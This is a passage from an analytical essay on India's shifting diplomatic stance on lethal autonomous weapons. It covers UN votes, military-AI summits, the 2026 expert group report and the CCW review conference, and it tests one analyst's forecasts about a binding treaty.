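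India abstained on the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In its explanation, India (2024) complained of parallel processes that duplicate the GGE's work. It had also voted against two paragraphs, one of which brought in human rights law and international criminal law. A year later, India (2025) voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained in the final vote, and India is not among them.

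The text had moved towards India's position at least as much as the reverse. The 2024 resolution led to open consultations outside the CCW, while the 2025 resolution ordered no more of these and called on CCW members to finish the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations". India could support that without accepting that the result must be binding. Still, the United States switched to voting against the 2025 text, so India, once much less accommodating than the United States, was now more so.

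That December, the Assembly also voted on a resolution on AI in nuclear forces. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, close to what Ray had urged Indian diplomats to insist on in 2019. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. India is not on the UN's list of opponents, so it must have abstained. It passed up an easy opportunity to take Ray's advice, though abstaining doesn't mean that India wants AI to command its arsenal.

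### Summits on military AI

Outside the UN, India has been more reluctant. In 2023 it did not endorse the "Call to Action" from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, or join the American political declaration on military AI. Both were voluntary, so a dislike of binding rules cannot explain India's decisions. India also declined to endorse the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 Seoul summit, which 61 countries supported.

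*AI in Warfare*, from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, calls this "wait and watch" and warns that India may have to seek changes to finished rules, as it did with nuclear agreements. Ray uses the same nuclear history to explain why India resists restrictive rules, while CENJOWS uses it to argue that India should help write them early. The warning has lost some force for these summits, since by RSIS's count only 40 of the 85 states at the 2026 summit gave their endorsement, and the United States and China were not among them.

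India was more willing to take part when the discussion moved to the UN. On 15 June 2026, it co-sponsored a session on military AI in Geneva. NDTV reported that Ambassador Charanjeet Singh repeated the guiding principle there that people stay accountable for the use of force. Singh asked for human judgement and oversight throughout a system's life cycle and equitable access to AI for developing countries, and he asked that the technology not be stigmatised. He also warned that parallel initiatives could produce competing sets of rules. Most of this is consistent with the position Ray described in an essay six years earlier.

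### Is "ambivalent" still the right word?

Other Indian analysts interpret India's position differently. The Carnegie Endowment's article treats the political declaration as a sensible first step, noting that a 1963 UN declaration on outer space led to a treaty in 1967. On this reading, India is less ambivalent than Ray suggests and wants a declaration first and a treaty later. But India has never specified what would have to happen before it accepted a binding instrument. Takshashila's brief describes India as "on the fence" and recommends that it move beyond ambiguity, with a binding instrument to follow once states have widely adopted norms of responsible use.

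IDSA finds a more consistent pattern. India stayed out of the nuclear treaties because they were unequal, and out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines because of its border with Pakistan. It joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which ban those weapons for everyone. But the Ottawa Convention also applies equally to all its members, so equal treatment is not enough to persuade India to accept a ban on a weapon it considers useful on its borders. Ray's 2018 paper lists many uses for autonomous weapons there. India does accept some restrictions on conventional weapons. India (2023) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it had joined all five CCW protocols.

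This record supports "by design" better than the evidence in Ray's essay did. India has changed its definition and its votes, and it now accepts a prohibition of some kind. But it has kept asking for a forum where it has a veto and for rules that don't restrict the technology itself. Its 2025 proposal would also exempt supervised weapons already in use. An undecided government would probably not protect the same interests so consistently.

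"Ambivalent" fits less well. It describes India's position on a binding instrument, which India favours in principle but keeps postponing, and on human control, to which it is "not entirely opposed". But India has been fairly clear about which weapons it wants to remain free to build and use. The review conference of November 2026 did not force India to choose whether to back a binding instrument. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

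## Could a binding treaty work, and how have Ray's expectations held up?

When Analytics India Magazine asked Ray, probably in early 2021, what the UN talks could achieve if a complete ban was unlikely, she predicted that the next steps would be divisive. States still had no common definition of the weapons. Most of the five permanent members of the Security Council would oppose a framework that seriously restricted them. India and others worried that rules would interfere with their economic plans. The need for consensus would limit any agreement, and members could decline to join it. She also feared a repeat of 2017, when a UN expert group on information security failed to reach consensus and produced no report.

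All of these are forecasts about what states will accept. Ray never says in the interview that a treaty would be undesirable. She thought the GGE's most important contribution was to establish that autonomous weapons need human control and a proper chain of command. She said this requirement would "in essence" rule out fully autonomous weapons and would answer the question of accountability, though imperfectly.

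*Formulating AI norms* (Ray, 2019), an earlier brief mostly about civilian AI, gives a reason to prefer law to loose principles. Ray argues that broad principles are dangerous when states apply them unevenly, because a principle loses its force once influential governments endorse it and then ignore it. She writes that ethics are voluntary while law is enforceable. A norm needs clear terms and consequences for breaking it. The GGE's eleven guiding principles do badly by that standard. A treaty would do better, though by less than her contrast between ethics and law implies, because no police force can make Russia or the United States comply.

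### Would Pakistan still want a ban?

Ray also worried about an arms race in South Asia. Pakistan had called for a ban in 2013, but she doubted it would keep that position if India developed and deployed LAWS.

Pakistan's statements mix principle with self-interest. Before the 2016 review conference, it told the UN that autonomous weapons would be illegal, unethical, inhumane, unaccountable and destabilising, and called for an immediate moratorium on producing them. In a submission on military AI, it argued that the law of armed conflict depends on human judgement, which machines cannot easily replicate. In 2021 Pakistan raised its concern about autonomous weapons alongside a complaint that others were stalling its proposals for a balance of conventional forces. In 2025 it complained that "destabilizing asymmetries" had emboldened one state in South Asia, plainly meaning India, and denied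 wanting an arms race.

A ban would spare Pakistan an arms race against a richer neighbour. If India deployed the weapons anyway, that benefit would disappear and only the legal and ethical objections would remain. Ray in effect expects that those objections would not be enough.

Pakistan has so far kept asking for a treaty, though in a later statement it softened the request to a CCW protocol with both prohibitions and regulations. It was still pressing for a decision in November 2026, eighteen months after India reportedly used the Israeli Harpy munition. This counts a little against Ray's forecast. But India may not have used the Harpy autonomously, and a government can campaign for a treaty while developing the weapons the treaty would ban.

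A good reply to Ray's argument is that mutual distrust is a reason to have binding rules. If India and Pakistan would each deploy these weapons mainly because they expect the other to, a commitment both could rely on would make both safer.

A binding treaty would be hard to make reliable. For example, an observer across the border couldn't tell which mode South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun was in. India has long insisted that nuclear disarmament be verifiable, and a rule about human control would be much harder to verify than a count of warheads. India also has to consider China, which Ray described in the interview as ostensibly supporting a ban on deployment while keeping its options open on development. A treaty that bound Pakistan but not China would give India little reason to join.

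### The report of September 2026

The first real test of Ray's forecasts since the interview was the GGE's last session under its old mandate, which opened on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening, records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours. They worked from a draft report based on the rolling text of 5 June and adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September.

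So the GGE avoided the fate of the information-security group, which it had come closer to sharing after its deadlock in 2021.

The group also narrowed what she had called the most fundamental gap. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already provisionally described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The final version adds that the system can cause death, and it excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing.

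In den Bosch explained shortly before the adoption that this refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A commander who sends drones to hunt for any tanks in a valley is using LAWS in this sense, but one who sends the same drones against a single tank column that the staff have identified, at a time they have set, is not.

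That reading is wider than India wanted. In its 2025 working paper, India asked for rules covering only weapons designed for use against humans, but In den Bosch said the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose and had not adopted them. India still joined the consensus.

States could agree on the description because it has no legal effect yet. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization", and Turkey stated for the record that it is descriptive and leaves later understandings open. Ray had said that states avoid a definition because it would settle what they regulate. The agreement is a better result than she expected, but it doesn't refute her explanation, because this description doesn't settle what they regulate.

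On human control, the report is more specific than the guiding principles. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, lists the main measures. States should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation;
- make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible;
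- guard against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust the machine too readily.

The report also keeps the guiding principle on accountability.

None of this rules out fully autonomous weapons, although Ray had thought human control would. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control. India had taken the same view a year earlier. A weapon that finds and attacks its targets unaided could meet the report's terms if its commanders set suitable limits beforehand.

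### What the group deleted

Many supporters of a treaty were disappointed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

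Other delegates at the meeting described what the final text left out. Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text had required the weapons to be reliable and predictable and their use to be traceable. Ireland regretted the removal of references to ethics and to legal reviews of modified weapons. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets. That last deletion matters most for Ray's idea of accountability. If a patrol boat can widen its own list of targets at sea, the officer who approved the original list is accountable for a different mission from the one the boat carries out.

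Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Norway still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations. Brazil had said so the week before on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had done the same for the convention's African members. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, firmly opposed simply renewing the old mandate, and its delegate said that the group had finished its task.

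India asked for a slower process. It called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the review conference to endorse them. It also asked for a mandate with enough time to "continue deliberations", in which states could also compare how they apply the elements at home, but it did not ask for negotiations. It repeated its warnings against stigmatising the technology and creating parallel sets of rules, and stressed that states face different "security realities". The transcript is unofficial, but its account of India's preference for the CCW matches India's written explanation of vote at the General Assembly in November 2025.

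### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day, and the members never adopted one. They had come with very different plans for the experts' next task. 日本時事新聞 compares those plans with the final decision.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
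| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, legal nature left open | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Early in the week, a clear majority supported the plan for a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's account of the drafting is the most detailed, though it appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. By Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and overnight it became an instrument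 with binding and non-binding elements.

At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text had been reduced to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been cut.

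The change of verb matters less than it may seem, because diplomats can bargain over a text whatever they call the exercise. The previous mandate also covered only the elements of an instrument, whereas the experts must now write the instrument itself. They must also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, and since they adopt their report by consensus, any member can block that recommendation too. The Associated Press reported that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026.

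Ray was right about the effect of consensus, since two determined opponents were more than enough to block agreement. Her forecast that "most" of the five permanent members would resist binding rules was only partly right. Russia and the United States did resist them, and on 29 October both had voted against a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations, which passed by 163 votes to 5, with China among the 9 abstentions. France, however, had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and Britain had asked only for a mandate that built on the report.

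The last stage of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and Løvold's account of it doesn't mention India. The outcome is close to what India had requested in September, with the elements endorsed, two more years of work and every decision by consensus. The result suited India, but that doesn't show that India shaped it. As long as Russia was refusing the word "negotiate", other states that disliked the word didn't need to object.

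### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. In September it added that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep control of them. In its working paper for the November conference, the United States made the more practical argument that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification.

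The American argument about revision is somewhat convincing because treaties are slow to change, although CCW members have amended one before, the protocol on mines. The claim about speed is less convincing, because under the American plan the first version of the text could have arrived as late as the end of 2029, two years later than the seven states wanted a draft protocol.

Those who want new law reply that general rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. A commander must avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but that rule doesn't specify how predictable a machine must be before the commander may rely on it. In September the ICRC complained that the GGE's report mostly restated general principles and lacked the detailed guidance that developers and users need. In its working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons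 designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. That limit would allow their use against a tank but not against a house that fighters are using, although the house may be a lawful target for other weapons.

The ICRC's proposal would distinguish between two weapons that Ray discusses together in her 2018 paper. It would ban a border gun that fires at people without an operator's approval, but could still allow a swarm that shoots down enemy drones over a city. This distinction seems sensible, though India would lose one of the border uses that Ray thought attractive.

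India's record on landmines suggests that it might accept a binding protocol that regulated autonomous guns, but that it is much less likely to accept a ban on them. India (2025), explaining its votes at the General Assembly, abstained on the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but praised the CCW's amended mines protocol for respecting the defence needs of states with long borders. Under that protocol, India has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find and has made its existing ones detectable. It has therefore accepted binding limits on a border weapon that it could keep. India also said that it could give up mines more easily once affordable alternatives could do the same defensive job, and an autonomous gun is an obvious candidate.

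### A treaty outside the convention

Some supporters of a treaty have lost patience with the CCW. In March, In den Bosch warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In August, before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to use another procedure if they could not agree on a mandate by consensus. Løvold now thinks that states serious about the problem will have to work outside the CCW.

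If no state had a veto, a willing majority could restore the rules on predictability and traceability and ban weapons that target people, without waiting for Moscow to instruct its delegation. A treaty could also set a standard for states that stayed out. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, could start the process. But the 163 votes in October were for negotiations among CCW members, so they do not show how many states would support talks in another forum. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the subject out of the convention. India and Russia also oppose moving it.

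Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using the weapons did not join. The main weakness of a treaty without India, Russia and the United States is that it would restrain mostly countries that already accept restraint. Even those countries might not stay in it for long. Le Poidevin notes that several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it.

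A treaty can sometimes affect countries outside it if its members stop selling them weapons or parts. This would have little effect on India, because the loitering munitions it used in 2025 came from Israel, which voted against the October resolution, and India is developing its own unmanned aircraft. Pakistan would then have to choose between joining a treaty that did not bind India and abandoning a cause it has supported since 2013. Ray predicts that Pakistan would abandon the cause.
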